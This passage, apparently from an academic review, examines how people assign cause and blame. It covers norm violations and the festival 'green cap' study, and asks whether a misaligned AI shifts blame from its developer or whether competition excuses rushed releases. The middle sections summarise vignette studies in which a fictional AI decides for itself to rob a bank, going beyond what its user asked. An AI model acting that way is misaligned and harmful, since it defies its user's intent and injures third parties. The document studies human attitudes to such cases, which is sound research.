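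The clearest answer comes from later experiments by Lara Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips in which, as Güver and Kneer report, people who broke a norm unknowingly got no higher causal ratings than people who kept to it. This result seems to support accounts based on blame, which predict it without any further assumption. Kirfel and Phillips favour a counterfactual explanation instead. They suggest that people don't regard the act as abnormal when the agent didn't know it was forbidden, and so are less inclined to imagine the agent doing something else. That is possible, but it makes the counterfactual account harder to tell apart from its rivals, because what seems abnormal now depends on the same facts about the agent's mind as blame does.

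Billy's rating went up when the rules forbade him to log in, even though nobody in the story about him and Suzy knew that two logins would delete any emails. In Kirfel and Lagnado's car park case, by contrast, the man who rarely parked there broke no rule by parking, and he got a higher rating only if a sign had warned him about the truck. Perhaps people need some reason to hold the outcome against someone, and either breaking a known rule or taking a known risk is enough.

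A developer that knowingly broke a safety rule, without suspecting that its system was faulty, would be in Billy's position. A developer that had never heard of the rule would be more like the people in Kirfel and Phillips's experiments, but it might not benefit from its ignorance. Güver and Kneer point out that ignorance of a norm does not normally excuse people who should have known about it, and most people would expect an AI company to know the rules of its industry.

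### The green cap

Güver and Kneer's own experiments concern rules that have nothing to do with the harm. Mark is now at a music festival, where Lauren runs the stage effects. She launches coloured powder over the crowd without knowing that it can burn. The powder touches Mark's cigarette, catches fire and injures several people. In one version, the festival forbids smoking. In another, it forbids going topless, and Mark comes in his underwear. In a third, the organisers have asked everyone to wear a green cap to help break a world record. Mark agrees but then changes his mind, and the attempt fails. A fourth version mentions no rule.

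Each of the 195 people in the analysis read one version. All three violations raised ratings of how much Mark caused the injuries and how much blame he deserved, compared with the version without a rule. In a second experiment, 287 people saw the version without a rule beside one of the others and rated Mark's conduct in both. The table gives the size of each increase in standard deviations.

| Rule that Mark broke | Cause, versions read separately | Blame, versions read separately | Cause, versions side by side | Blame, versions side by side |
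|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Dress code | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Green cap | 0.45 | 0.44 | −0.04 | 0.02 |

The result is hard for the counterfactual account to explain. Even if people imagine Mark wearing the cap, he is still smoking and the powder still catches fire. The unrelated policy in the story of Alice and Zoe was different, because Zoe's obeying it would have prevented the email. The result is also hard for Sytsma's view to explain, because he has said that a norm violation must be connected to the outcome to affect causal ratings.

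Güver and Kneer conclude that people dislike Mark for ignoring the rules, want to blame him, and therefore exaggerate his causal role. They take the second experiment as confirmation. When people compared two versions that differed only in whether there was a rule, most gave Mark the same causal rating in both. Over 70% did so for the dress code, and over 80% did so for the cap.

Someone who holds Sytsma's view could answer that readers may have inferred from Mark's broken promise, which spoiled the record for everybody, that he was also careless with his cigarette. Careless smoking would be relevant to a fire, just as bad driving is relevant to a crash. Güver and Kneer checked whether people thought Mark had known about the injuries in advance or had wanted them, and the broken rules made no significant difference to either. In a later experiment they asked whether the accident was foreseeable.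 People who knew how the story ended thought it more foreseeable when Mark had broken a rule, but this was partly hindsight, and after correcting for that, foreseeability could not explain the effect. Inferred carelessness could still explain it. A defender of the counterfactual account might add that a broken rule makes people think about Mark's choices in general, including his choice to smoke.

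The increase for the cap is also uncertain on its own. It comes from about fifty people in each group, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.86. However, Güver and Kneer found the pattern again with a different story, and their five experiments had 2,688 participants in all.

The result for the smoking ban was different. The increase of 0.70 is still large, though it isn't directly comparable with the 1.01 above it in the table because the two experiments standardise the difference in different ways. Only about a third of participants gave Mark the same causal rating with and without the ban when they saw the two side by side. Most people apparently think that breaking a relevant rule really makes someone more of a cause, even after comparing the cases. That fits Sytsma's view, and the counterfactual account, better than the idea that the whole effect is a bias.

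No single explanation covers all the results. Norms affect how people judge wires and dice, which deserve no blame, and the green cap affected how people judged Mark even though it made no difference to the fire. Livengood and Rose think that some version of both the blame view and the norm view could be correct, and the later experiments make this more likely. If both are correct, that would also explain why misconduct raises ratings so much more than malfunctions or bad luck do, since misconduct can affect both the alternatives people imagine and how much they want to blame the person.

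The side-by-side experiment also suggests a way to keep unrelated misconduct, such as a missed paperwork deadline, from counting against the AI developer. One could ask people whether they would judge the early release differently if the developer had met the deadline.

### How people get from cause to blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe reverse the order of Alicke's steps. In their Path Model of Blame, people reach a judgment of blame by answering a series of questions, and an early one is about causality.

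An observer first notices that an event has violated a norm, then asks whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons, since a good reason can remove most of the blame and a bad one can increase it. If the act was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent had a duty to prevent the outcome and then whether the agent had the capacity to prevent it, which includes being able to foresee it. The observer assigns a lot of blame to an agent who had both the duty and the capacity, and little to one who lacked either.

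In the running example, many people were harmed, and the harm depended on the early release. An observer would therefore say the developer caused it, even if they thought the system's unintended goal was the more important cause. The developer did not intend the harm, so the observer next considers whether it had a duty to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so. Most people would say that a company has a duty to check a product that could hurt people. The developer also had the capacity, because its staff had a test that would have exposed the fault and needed only time to finish it.

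The release was intentional, however, so an observer who asks about the release instead of the harm will take the other branch and consider the developer's reason for releasing, which was the fear that a rival would get ahead. The same developer can therefore be on both branches, and its lawyers would have to decide which one to argue about. They could argue about capacity by claiming that nobody could have foreseen the fault, or about reasons by claiming that it was better for this company to get there first than for its rival to do so. The second claim does not show that the company was unable to wait.

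The Path Model and culpable control are more compatible than they look. The Path Model describes what observers need to establish before they can justify blaming someone. Alicke claims that people who already want to blame an agent will find that the agent meets those conditions. An observer could go through every step in the right order and still, because of a green cap, be too quick to judge that the agent caused the harm.

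### Minor causes and heavy blame

In the Path Model, causality is mostly a yes-or-no question. Once an agent counts as a cause, the amount of blame depends on intention, reasons, duty and capacity. Ratings of blame can therefore change without ratings of cause changing, though the two usually rise and fall together, as they did in the festival case.

People can blame someone whose job was to prevent a harm even when they give that person a low causal rating. If a lifeguard falls asleep on duty while a strong current carries a swimmer out to sea, people might well say that the current caused the drowning and give the lifeguard a much lower causal rating. They cannot blame the current, but they would still blame the lifeguard, who had a duty to watch and could have saved the swimmer.

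The spilled bottle in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment may be another case. Participants saw Mike, who knocked the bottle over by accident, as more of a cause than Peter, who deliberately pushed the man about to catch it. The researchers did not ask about blame, but it would be surprising if people blamed Mike more than Peter. If they didn't, the causal ratings did not simply reflect blame. Grinfeld and colleagues' exam study is direct evidence that ratings of responsibility and cause can move in opposite directions, although it concerned credit for passing rather than blame for a harm.

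After an AI disaster, a government inspector who had a duty to check the developer's tests but never looked at them would be in the lifeguard's position. Few people would name the inspector as "the" cause, but many might still blame the inspector heavily. The executive who ordered the early release could, like Peter, get a lower causal rating than the original source of the danger and still get most of the blame.

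No experiment seems to have tested whether superseding applies to blame as well as to cause. Gill and colleagues note that accounts based on blame, responsibility or accountability could explain their results only if those judgments showed the same pattern. One person's misconduct would have to increase the blame on that person more when the other person had misbehaved too. They left this for future research. In the festival experiment, participants rated how far Mark and Lauren had each caused the injuries, but they rated only Mark for blame. Their answers therefore cannot show whether his breaking a rule made Lauren seem less blameworthy for launching the powder.

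The Path Model gives a reason to expect less superseding for blame than for cause. If a hospital deliberately switched off the required monitoring, people would probably see the developer as less of a cause of the patients' deaths. But the hospital's misconduct would not change the developer's duty or ability to finish its safety test. As long as people still saw the release as a cause at all, they could blame the developer almost as much as before.

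## Does a misaligned AI take blame away from its developer?

People can rate one party as less of a cause of a harm when another party did something wrong. An AI's misbehaviour might lower its developer's rating in this way, but that may depend on whether people see the AI as a separate party or as the developer's product.

### Tools that malfunction

Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, adapted the pen story to a vending machine. A professor always pulls its red lever and an assistant always pulls its black one. Later, a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one. In one version, both levers work, but professors aren't allowed to take pencils and this professor knows it. In another, the professor breaks no rule. He pulls the red lever to get an eraser, but it also drops a broken pencil, as it regularly does. Participants said which person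 or which lever had caused the problem, and they could choose both.

The researchers analysed answers from 258 of the 403 participants. When the professor broke the rule, people tended to name him rather than the assistant, but they didn't favour his lever over the other one. When the lever malfunctioned, they tended to name it, but they didn't favour the professor who had pulled it. Participants knew that this lever often malfunctioned, so they were not just picking out something unusual. Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*, also found that malfunctions affect causal judgments about artefacts much as immoral acts affect causal judgments about people.

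When a person breaks a norm by using a tool, the violation also seems to count against the person and not the tool. In another of the 2017 experiments, a garden owner wants his two gardeners to use only one fertiliser, because a mixture could damage the plants. One of them uses a second fertiliser, and the plants that received both dry up. The 439 people in the analysis were more inclined to single out that gardener than the fertiliser he used. Similarly, a developer's decision to race might make the developer seem more of a cause without changing how people see the system's behaviour.

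So a machine can break a norm without its user automatically sharing in the violation. But participants compared the professor with the assistant, and one lever with the other. They didn't have to choose between the professor and his lever, so the vending machine case doesn't show that a tool's fault reduces the cause or blame people assign to its user.

A third experiment comes closer, although nothing malfunctions in it and nobody breaks a rule. Some participants described how the professor could have acted differently, some how the red lever could have worked differently, and the rest just described the story. Everyone then rated both from 0 to 100. Thinking about the professor's options raised his average rating from 18.2 to 33.0, and thinking about the lever raised its average from 8.6 to 20.1. Neither exercise lowered the other rating. People who had thought about the lever gave the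 professor 24.4, slightly above the 18.2 from those who only described the story. If the same is true of AI, news reports about how a system should have behaved would make it seem more of a cause without making its developer seem less of one.

### An AI that breaks into a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with British and American participants about an AI that makes plans. In most of the stories, a widely used AI system breaks into hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

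In the first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided for itself to rob the bank. On average, they rated this misaligned AI as more of a cause than Brown (80.4 vs. 42.2) and more to blame (78.4 vs. 45.0).

A human accomplice who robbed a bank in response to Brown's request would probably also have been rated higher than Brown. In the story, the AI weighed its options, broke the law and acted last, while Brown only made a vague request. The study therefore shows that people are willing to blame an AI, but not that they blame it because it is an AI. When participants explained their ratings, 26% of the answers mentioned intent or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

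The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. In one version, Brown tells it to break into accounts at the bank to get the money. In another, he asks only for money, as before. In the third, he asks for nothing but tells the AI that he has political ambitions and needs money. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and decides to rob the bank.

| What the AI decided | User, cause | AI, cause | User, blame | AI, blame |
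|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 82.4 | 61.8 | 87.2 | 47.1 |
| The means | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Both goal and means | 48.1 | 78.2 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

In the last two rows, participants judged a system that has the wrong goal and one that pursues a harmless goal in a harmful way about equally, although AI researchers often distinguish the two. Participants also gave Brown nearly half of the maximum blame for a robbery he hadn't asked for, though he had only talked about his plans.

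The first row differs because people rated the user above the AI, even though the AI carried out the robbery. In Cheung and colleagues' murder case, people rated the attacker above the man who instructed him. Carro and Lagnado attribute the contrast to autonomy. A hired attacker can refuse, but people may see an AI that follows orders as a mechanism that passes on its user's intention. When the AI chooses its own means, the user seems to have less influence on the outcome.

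However, the study varied the user's guilt along with the AI's autonomy, since ordering a bank robbery breaks a norm and asking for money does not. Abnormal inflation would raise the causal rating of the user who ordered the robbery, and superseding would lower the AI's rating. Both changes occurred, so they might have little to do with how autonomous the AI seemed.

### When the AI gives the orders

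Carro and Lagnado's third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and Brown broke into the accounts. When the AI only told him to make money, the 82 people who read that version rated him 92.7 as a cause and the AI 27.4. When it told him to rob the bank, another 78 people rated him 84.4 and the AI 56.3.

Together with the second study, these results show that people blamed an AI less than a human for the same decision. An AI that chose to rob the bank got a blame rating of 73.8, compared with 93.9 for Brown when he made that choice.

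Judging by the two studies, a human's wrongdoing seems to excuse an AI much more than an AI's wrongdoing excuses a human. When Brown ordered the robbery instead of leaving the means to the AI, the AI's average blame fell by 26.6 points. When the AI ordered it, Brown's average blame fell by only 6.8 points. In the same comparisons, the AI's average rating as a cause fell by 17.7 points and Brown's by 8.3.

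The comparison has three limitations. Many of Brown's ratings were close to the top of the scale, where a drop may be harder to detect. The role-swapped story is also strange, because the AI wants the money for its own political campaign, and some readers may not have taken it seriously. Finally, Brown robs the bank himself, whereas a developer only releases the system that commits the crime. People might accept the AI's misbehaviour as a better excuse for someone further from the crime.

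### Ratings for all three parties

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In the version where Brown orders the robbery, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them. The developer released it anyway, to get to market quickly and outpace competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the robbery, the developer had not done enough security testing to meet current technical standards, and experts said the developer could have anticipated the failure with proper tests. Brown also leaves the AI running while he goes grocery shopping, although the developer says users are expected to supervise it. The analysis included 81 people for the first version and 78 for the second.

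| Rating | Who chose the robbery | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | User | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Cause | AI | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Blame | User | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Blame | AI | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Foresight | User | 71.3 | 53.5 | 80.8 |
| Foresight | AI | 25.1 | 60.5 | 61.7 |

When the AI was misaligned, participants blamed the developer most, 13.7 points more than the AI. The averages and statistical test in Carro and Lagnado's appendix support this (p = .004), although their discussion says that participants found the AI significantly more blameworthy. The developer's causal rating was also higher than the AI's, by 8.5 points, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .058).

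The developer's ratings for cause and blame were each about four points higher when the AI chose the robbery than when it followed orders, but neither difference was statistically significant. These ratings are the best evidence on whether misalignment protects a developer, and they show no sign that people moved blame from the company to the disobedient AI.

A weakness of the comparison is that the two versions differ in more than what the AI did. The obedient AI has a criminal user, who may have drawn some blame away from the developer. If a misaligned AI draws away a similar amount, the developer's ratings would look the same in both versions, even though the developer lost some blame in each. The developers also did different things. A clean test would keep the developer and the user the same and change only the AI's behaviour.

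Participants thought the developer with worrying test results could have foreseen the harm much better than the one that left its test half-finished (foresight ratings of 80.8 and 61.7), but they blamed the two about equally. A company apparently wouldn't reduce its blame by avoiding tests that might reveal problems.

### Does naming the developer help anyone else?

Carro and Lagnado's abstract reports that including the developer reduced the causal rating of the user but not of the AI. This finding comes from comparing the fourth study with the second, which didn't mention a developer. The table shows results from every study in which Brown asks only for money and the AI decides to rob the bank.

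| Study | Details that differ | User, cause | AI, cause | User, blame | AI, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None added | 42.2 | 80.4 | 45.0 | 78.4 |
| Second | User wants money for a political campaign | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Fourth | Developer tested too little; user goes shopping | 38.1 | 73.3 | 36.4 | 68.5 |
| Fifth | AI has two components | 25.0 | 68.7 and 78.4 | 28.2 | 69.9 and 79.3 |

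Between the second study and the fourth, the user's causal rating fell by 12.8 points (p = .040) and his blame rating by 13.3 (p = .044). The AI's ratings fell by 6.2 and 5.3 points, and neither drop was significant. The researchers tested whether the user's ratings fell more than the AI's and found no significant difference, so the results don't show that the developer affected ratings of the user more than ratings of the AI.

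When the user ordered the robbery, naming the developer did not reliably change the causal or blame ratings of the user or the AI. The user's average causal rating was about three points higher than in the second study, and the AI's was about eight points lower, the opposite of what the abstract suggests.

The researchers also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random, so the comparison is not a proper experiment. Participants averaged about 46 years old in the fourth study and 38 in the second. The stories differed too. Everyone in the second study learned that Brown wanted to fund a political campaign, which might have made him seem more suspicious. The fourth study left this out, as did the first, so the first study's wording is a closer match. Causal ratings in the fourth study were only 4.1 points lower for the user and 7.1 points lower for the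 AI than in the first.

The user's causal rating was even lower in the fifth study, at 25.0, although that study never mentioned a developer. Something other than the developer could therefore have lowered his rating in the fourth study too. The data do not reliably show that naming the developer reduces the causal responsibility or blame people assign to the AI, and the evidence that it reduces what they assign to the user is weak.

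The fifth study described the AI as two components, a language model that interpreted Brown's request and planned the robbery, and a separate tool that carried out the plan. People saw the tool, which acted later, as more of a cause than the language model. When Brown had ordered the robbery himself, the difference between the components was smaller and not significant (56.7 for the tool and 51.8 for the model), and Brown's rating was 88.7.

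When the AI was divided into a language model and a tool, the language model's average causal rating was 68.7, compared with 79.5 for the undivided AI. Carro and Lagnado conclude that dividing the AI reduced its causal rating, but the two components' ratings average 73.5, and the tool scored almost as high as the undivided AI. A developer that bought one of its system's components could blame the supplier, but nothing in these results suggests that this would make the whole system seem less of a cause.

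### Why other studies seem to disagree

Studies of cars and robots have produced seemingly contradictory results on whether people blame machines more than humans, partly because the studies made different comparisons.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) told participants about a car that kills a pedestrian. A main driver controls the car and a second driver can step in, and either may be a human or a machine. In some stories the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian, so only the second driver has made a mistake. In the first study (786 people), making the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 64 points out of 100. Whether the driver was human or machine made no reliable difference.

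In other stories, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in, so both are at fault. Here, humans were rated about 17 points higher than machines. A machine acting as the main driver was rated lower when the second driver was a human (57.2) than when it was another machine (68.0). In the second study (382 people), a machine with a human backup was also rated lower (59.5) than one that drove alone (75.6).

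These results are limited evidence that a developer will escape lightly whenever a human shares the blame with its AI. The gap between humans and machines was much smaller in the last of the studies, at 2.6 points among 2,000 people. The human in these stories is the car's user, not someone who built it. Participants rated either the car or its manufacturer, and the researchers combined the two ratings. A careless driver therefore reduced the combined blame on the car and its manufacturer, but the study doesn't show how people would divide blame between them.

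Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. This need not conflict with the earlier result, which was about two drivers sharing a car, because this study compared a self-driving vehicle with a human driving a car. *Humans, machines, and double standards* also found that people thought human drivers' choices were more permissible than those of automated vehicles in dilemmas where someone will be hurt whatever the driver does. This may be because people can imagine themselves in the driver's seat with a split second to decide. A developer that cuts a safety test short has longer to think, so people could be less sympathetic to it.

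Blame also depends on control. In an experiment reported in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver even when they accepted that he had become less able to step in, for example because his mind had wandered. Other research found that people hold the vehicle or its manufacturer more responsible when the car has no pedals, steering wheel or other means of overriding it.

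In the bank story, Brown went shopping when he could have watched the AI, yet he got only 36.4 for blame. The difference may be that everyone knows drivers have a duty to watch the road, but few people think they have to watch an AI assistant while it works. If so, an AI developer would find it harder than a carmaker to blame careless users, at least until supervising AI systems becomes as familiar a duty as watching the road.

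Other studies put a human and a machine in the same position. Carro and Lagnado report that *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same farming decision, which agrees with the role-swap results. This was expected, partly because blame usually requires a guilty mind, and people may doubt that a machine knows what it is doing. Carro and Lagnado also cite two exceptions. In a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues, people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save others. In a 2025 study by Qiao and colleagues, an AI and a human in healthcare received similar ratings for cause and blame.

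The studies from 2020 and 2021 are mainly of historical interest, because most of their participants had probably never used a self-driving car or talked with a capable AI. Participants in the bank studies could compare the AI in the story with writing assistants that they or their colleagues used. People who use such a system every day may have firmer views about what it can decide for itself, and those views could favour either answer.

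More recent work suggests that the broken norm matters more than the kind of agent that broke it. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people, using driving, medical and military scenarios in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. People blamed an agent more when it had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether the agent was human.

Their third study also found that blame for one agent reduced blame for the other. This is the closest evidence so far that something like superseding applies to blame as well as to cause. It suggests that a misaligned AI might take some blame away from its developer, but the human and the machine in the study acted independently, while a developer builds the system whose behaviour is at issue.

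### Can a machine deserve blame at all?

Some people think blaming a machine makes no sense and others are quite willing to do it, so an average blame rating of 68.5 for an AI doesn't mean that most people think it deserves about two-thirds of the maximum.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the blame people assign to AI systems, their developers and their users depends on how harmful people think the AI's decision was and whether the system came with an explanation of that decision. In the third study, the researchers tried to make the AI seem more or less autonomous, but participants' views of its autonomy did not change as intended. The researchers then read the reasons people gave for their answers. Whether someone blamed the AI depended most on their attitude to the idea of blaming machines.

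Carro and Lagnado think people blamed the AI more in some stories because it had more autonomy, but the failed manipulation suggests that a sentence or two in a story may do little to change what people already believe about machines. In their fourth study, opinions varied more about the misaligned AI's blame (standard deviation 30.0) than about the developer's (23.3). After a real disaster, people might broadly agree that the developer was to blame while disagreeing about whether its AI was.

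People are more likely to blame an AI if they think it has something like a human mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found this in three studies, one based on real-life scenarios and two experiments that varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. Carro and Lagnado cite this work as showing that seeing a mind in an AI also makes the humans involved seem less accountable, but in the abstract, Joo writes only that the studies explored whether the company's culpability fell.

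Joo warns that companies could use an AI as a scapegoat. A developer that has given its system a name, a voice and a personality would be well placed to do this. It could describe the disaster as the system's decision, which would encourage people to see the system as an agent. The bank studies suggest that this might not work if people also knew that the developer had neglected its tests. The story in those studies presented the AI as an agent about as strongly as a story could, and participants still blamed the developer more than the AI.

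### Blaming, punishing and paying

People can blame an AI without thinking it should be punished or could compensate anyone. Carro and Lagnado mention two American teenagers who died by suicide after forming intense attachments to chatbots. Their families blame the chatbots but are suing the companies that made them. An AI system owns nothing, so it can't pay damages. Deleting or retraining it could serve as punishment, but the developer would probably do that anyway to stop the harm from recurring.

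The participants in the bank studies did not say whom they would punish or who should pay. Their blame ratings don't show this either, because a person can give an AI 70 out of 100 for blame and still expect the developer to cover all the losses. Blaming the AI also did not take blame away from anyone else. When the AI chose the robbery, the average ratings for the user, the AI and the developer added up to 187.

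The difference would matter if people had to divide 100% of the blame among the developer, the AI and the user. Converting those averages into shares gives the developer 44%, the AI 37% and the user 19%. If a court divided damages this way, someone would have to pay the AI's 37%, most obviously the developer, which built and released it. So the developer might gain from its AI's bad reputation only if the court subtracted the AI's share without assigning it to anyone.

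### Racing and misalignment together

In the AI case, the developer was racing and its system was misaligned, but no developer in Carro and Lagnado's stories fits both descriptions. One releases its AI early to outpace competitors, and the AI obeys its user. Another neglects its tests for no stated reason, and its AI chooses to rob a bank. Because competition is never the only difference between the stories, we can't tell from the ratings whether it made the first developer look worse or gave it an excuse.

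None of the other experiments described here varies both factors either. Doing so would take four versions of one story, in which the developer always cuts short the same test, but a rival either is or isn't about to overtake it and the AI either does or doesn't follow its instructions. It would also be worth including a developer that finished its tests, because the experiments on superseding suggest that another party's fault reduces blame more for the innocent than for the guilty. A misaligned AI might therefore take a lot of blame away from a careful company but very little from one that was racing.

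## Does competition excuse the developer in people's eyes?

A developer that cut a safety test short because a rival was catching up could use the rivalry as an excuse in three ways. It could say that everyone was doing it, which denies that its release was abnormal; that it was under pressure, which denies that it had a real choice; or that a rival would have done it anyway, which denies that its choice made any difference. The experiments mostly concern the third excuse, and they give clearer evidence that people act on it than that observers accept it.

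### "Everyone was doing it"

This claim is about what companies usually do, not what they ought to do. In the pen experiments, what a whole group usually did had no significant effect on causal ratings, so common practice alone may not help the developer much. The double-prevention experiments favour the developer more, because people saw removing a safeguard as less of a cause when the safeguard was unusual.

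*If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) suggests that someone who breaks a norm may seem more responsible partly because it is hard to imagine another person in the same position doing the same. If every company in an industry cuts its tests short, it is easy to imagine another company doing so. A developer that says everyone was doing it may therefore persuade people mainly by suggesting that somebody else would have caused the harm.

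Common practice can also affect what people are willing to do. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, give the example of doping in sport. Most athletes say they detest it, but an athlete who believes others are doping may come to think it acceptable or even necessary.

### "We were under pressure"

People hesitate to hold someone responsible for failing to do the impossible. Wu and Gerstenberg discuss a model by Petrocelli and colleagues that expresses this idea as a product of two likelihoods. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, his responsibility depends on how easily he could have driven more slowly, multiplied by how likely the pedestrian would then have been to escape. For an AI developer, pressure from competitors would lower the first likelihood, and a rival waiting to release the same kind of system would lower the second.

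The model did poorly when Wu and Gerstenberg tested it on judgments about people who had helped to build a ship. It best explained the answers of only 10 of the 50 participants. But the experiment varied how busy the helpers were, which is not much like fear of a competitor, so the result is little evidence about whether people accept pressure as an excuse.

On Malle and colleagues' account of blame, competition is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because it gave the developer a reason not to finish its test but the developer could still have finished it. An observer could believe that the company feared losing its lead and still think it should have accepted the loss. In Carro and Lagnado's bank studies, people gave most of the maximum blame to the developer that released its system early to outpace competitors. The competitive pressure may have reduced the blame a little, but it clearly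 did not excuse the developer.

### Companies and profit

Whether people think of the developer as frightened or greedy may matter as much as the pressure it was under. In the respirator experiment, a doctor's contempt for his patient made people more inclined to say he had ended the patient's life. People may react similarly to a company that risked other people's safety for money, but the experiment was about contempt, not profit. The green cap experiment suggests that merely disliking someone can also raise causal ratings.

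The evidence that people judge companies more harshly than individuals is no stronger. In Stuart and Kneer's farming study, people blamed both a human and a corporation more than a robot, which doesn't establish that they blame corporations more than humans. A fair test would ask people to judge the same rushed decision made by a company or by a lone inventor, and would vary whether each acted for profit or to keep a dangerous rival from getting ahead.

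People seem to hold those who make a company's decisions more responsible than those who carry them out. Wu and Gerstenberg cite research by Gantman and colleagues on this, and suggest that the person carrying out an order seems easier to replace. An engineer who released the system on instructions could say that the company would have found another engineer. The executive who gave the instructions could make the same argument. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer of the energy company Enron, went to prison for his part in hiding its losses before it collapsed. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

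### "A rival would have done it anyway"

Economists call this the replacement excuse. Falk and colleagues tested how far people act on it by offering students money to let mice die. In one condition, 124 students each decided alone whether to take €10 and have a laboratory gas one healthy young mouse, or take nothing and save it. Another 128 students made the same choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. Each person who chose the money got €10, but if even one person did, all eight mice died.

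Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. In the groups, 58.6% did. Every group had at least one person who took it, so all 128 mice in that condition died, although two in five students had tried to save them. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that the laboratory would have gassed in any case, but the students learned this only afterwards.)

The reasoning behind the excuse is simple arithmetic. Suppose the money is worth 1 to a student and the mice's deaths are as bad as losing an amount c. Let p be the chance that the other seven all refuse. Then:

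value of taking the money = 1 − c

value of refusing = −(1 − p) × c

A student who refuses gives up the €10, and the mice die anyway unless everyone else refuses too. Taking the money is at least as good as refusing whenever c is no greater than 1/p, where p is the chance that refusing saves the mice and c is how bad the deaths seem relative to how good the money is. A student deciding alone has a p of 1, and takes the money only if the death seems no worse than the €10 is good. If p is 0.1, the same reasoning allows a student to take the money even if the deaths seem ten times as bad as the money is good.

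Relying on the excuse can also help make it true. Each person who would take the money anyway lowers p for the rest, so some of them decide to take it too, and p falls further. Similarly, when two companies are racing and each says the other would have released, both may be right, but only because both were willing to release.

The students who thought that they were unlikely to make a difference were much more likely to take the money. Falk and colleagues asked them to estimate their chances of making a difference after they had decided, so some who took the money may have convinced themselves that the others would too. But 87 uninvolved people who later estimated the same chances for a similar experiment gave about the same answers as the participants. Of the students who were sure that they could not save the mice, 17.9% still refused the money, so not everyone reasoned from consequences.

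A similar experiment replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Students could keep €10 or let €15 go to the charity. When they decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where a single student keeping the money cancelled the group's €120 donation, 58.3% kept it and none of the 15 groups donated anything. Another 240 students decided one after another, knowing the earlier choices, and 72.1% kept the money.

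That last condition distinguishes a rival that has already acted from one that only might. About 95% of students kept the money when someone earlier in the line had already destroyed the donation, but only about 32% did when it was still intact and someone further down the line could destroy it. People were much more willing to act selfishly when the harm was certain than when they could only predict it. A developer that releases a dangerous system after its rival has released one is like the students whose donation was already destroyed, but the developer in the AI case went first.

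In the first round, 43.3% of the students who decided first kept the money, which is not reliably more than among those who decided alone. When the same groups played again, the share rose to 76.7%. By then, most of those who had tried to save the donation had seen somebody else destroy it. If companies learn the same way, one that held back and watched a rival go ahead may be less willing to hold back again.

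Researchers dispute how much of this is due to competition. In an earlier experiment by Falk and Szech, people were more willing to let a mouse die for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir got the same result, but using additional treatments, they traced it to the traders' repeated decisions rather than to the market. In the charity experiment, by contrast, playing again made people more selfish in groups but hardly changed the choices of those who decided alone. However, that experiment had only one repetition and 79 people deciding alone, which may have been too little to reveal an effect of repetition itself.

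### When a norm forbids it

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran experiments on whether people use the replacement excuse to justify serving themselves. An earlier version of the paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reports that people were more likely to commit a selfish act if somebody else might do it instead, but only when no social norm classed the act as immoral. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir more cautiously describe their data only as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

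The students in the mouse experiment did act on the excuse, although many people would call having a mouse killed for €10 immoral. The two findings fit together if there was no clear norm about this, and the 46.0% who took the money when deciding alone suggest there wasn't. But this explanation comes after the fact, and the mouse experiment could equally be a counterexample.

If Bartling and Özdemir are right, a developer is less likely to act on the excuse of competition when its industry has a settled rule against releasing untested systems. People might judge others the same way, and so be least likely to accept the excuse from a company that had plainly broken a rule. This is an inference, because these experiments measured what people did themselves, not how they judged others.

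### Do observers accept the excuse?

The uninvolved people in Falk and colleagues' study only estimated how often a choice would make a difference. Nobody asked them whether that made it acceptable to take the money. Wu and Gerstenberg's experiments are more relevant because their participants judged other people.

In the first experiment, 50 people read about a village that builds ships. Each ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Participants saw who had helped and how many others of the same trade could have stepped in, from none to three, and rated each helper's responsibility for the ship from 0 to 100. If each of n possible replacements would have agreed to help with probability p, the chance that at least one would have done so is:

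replaceability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

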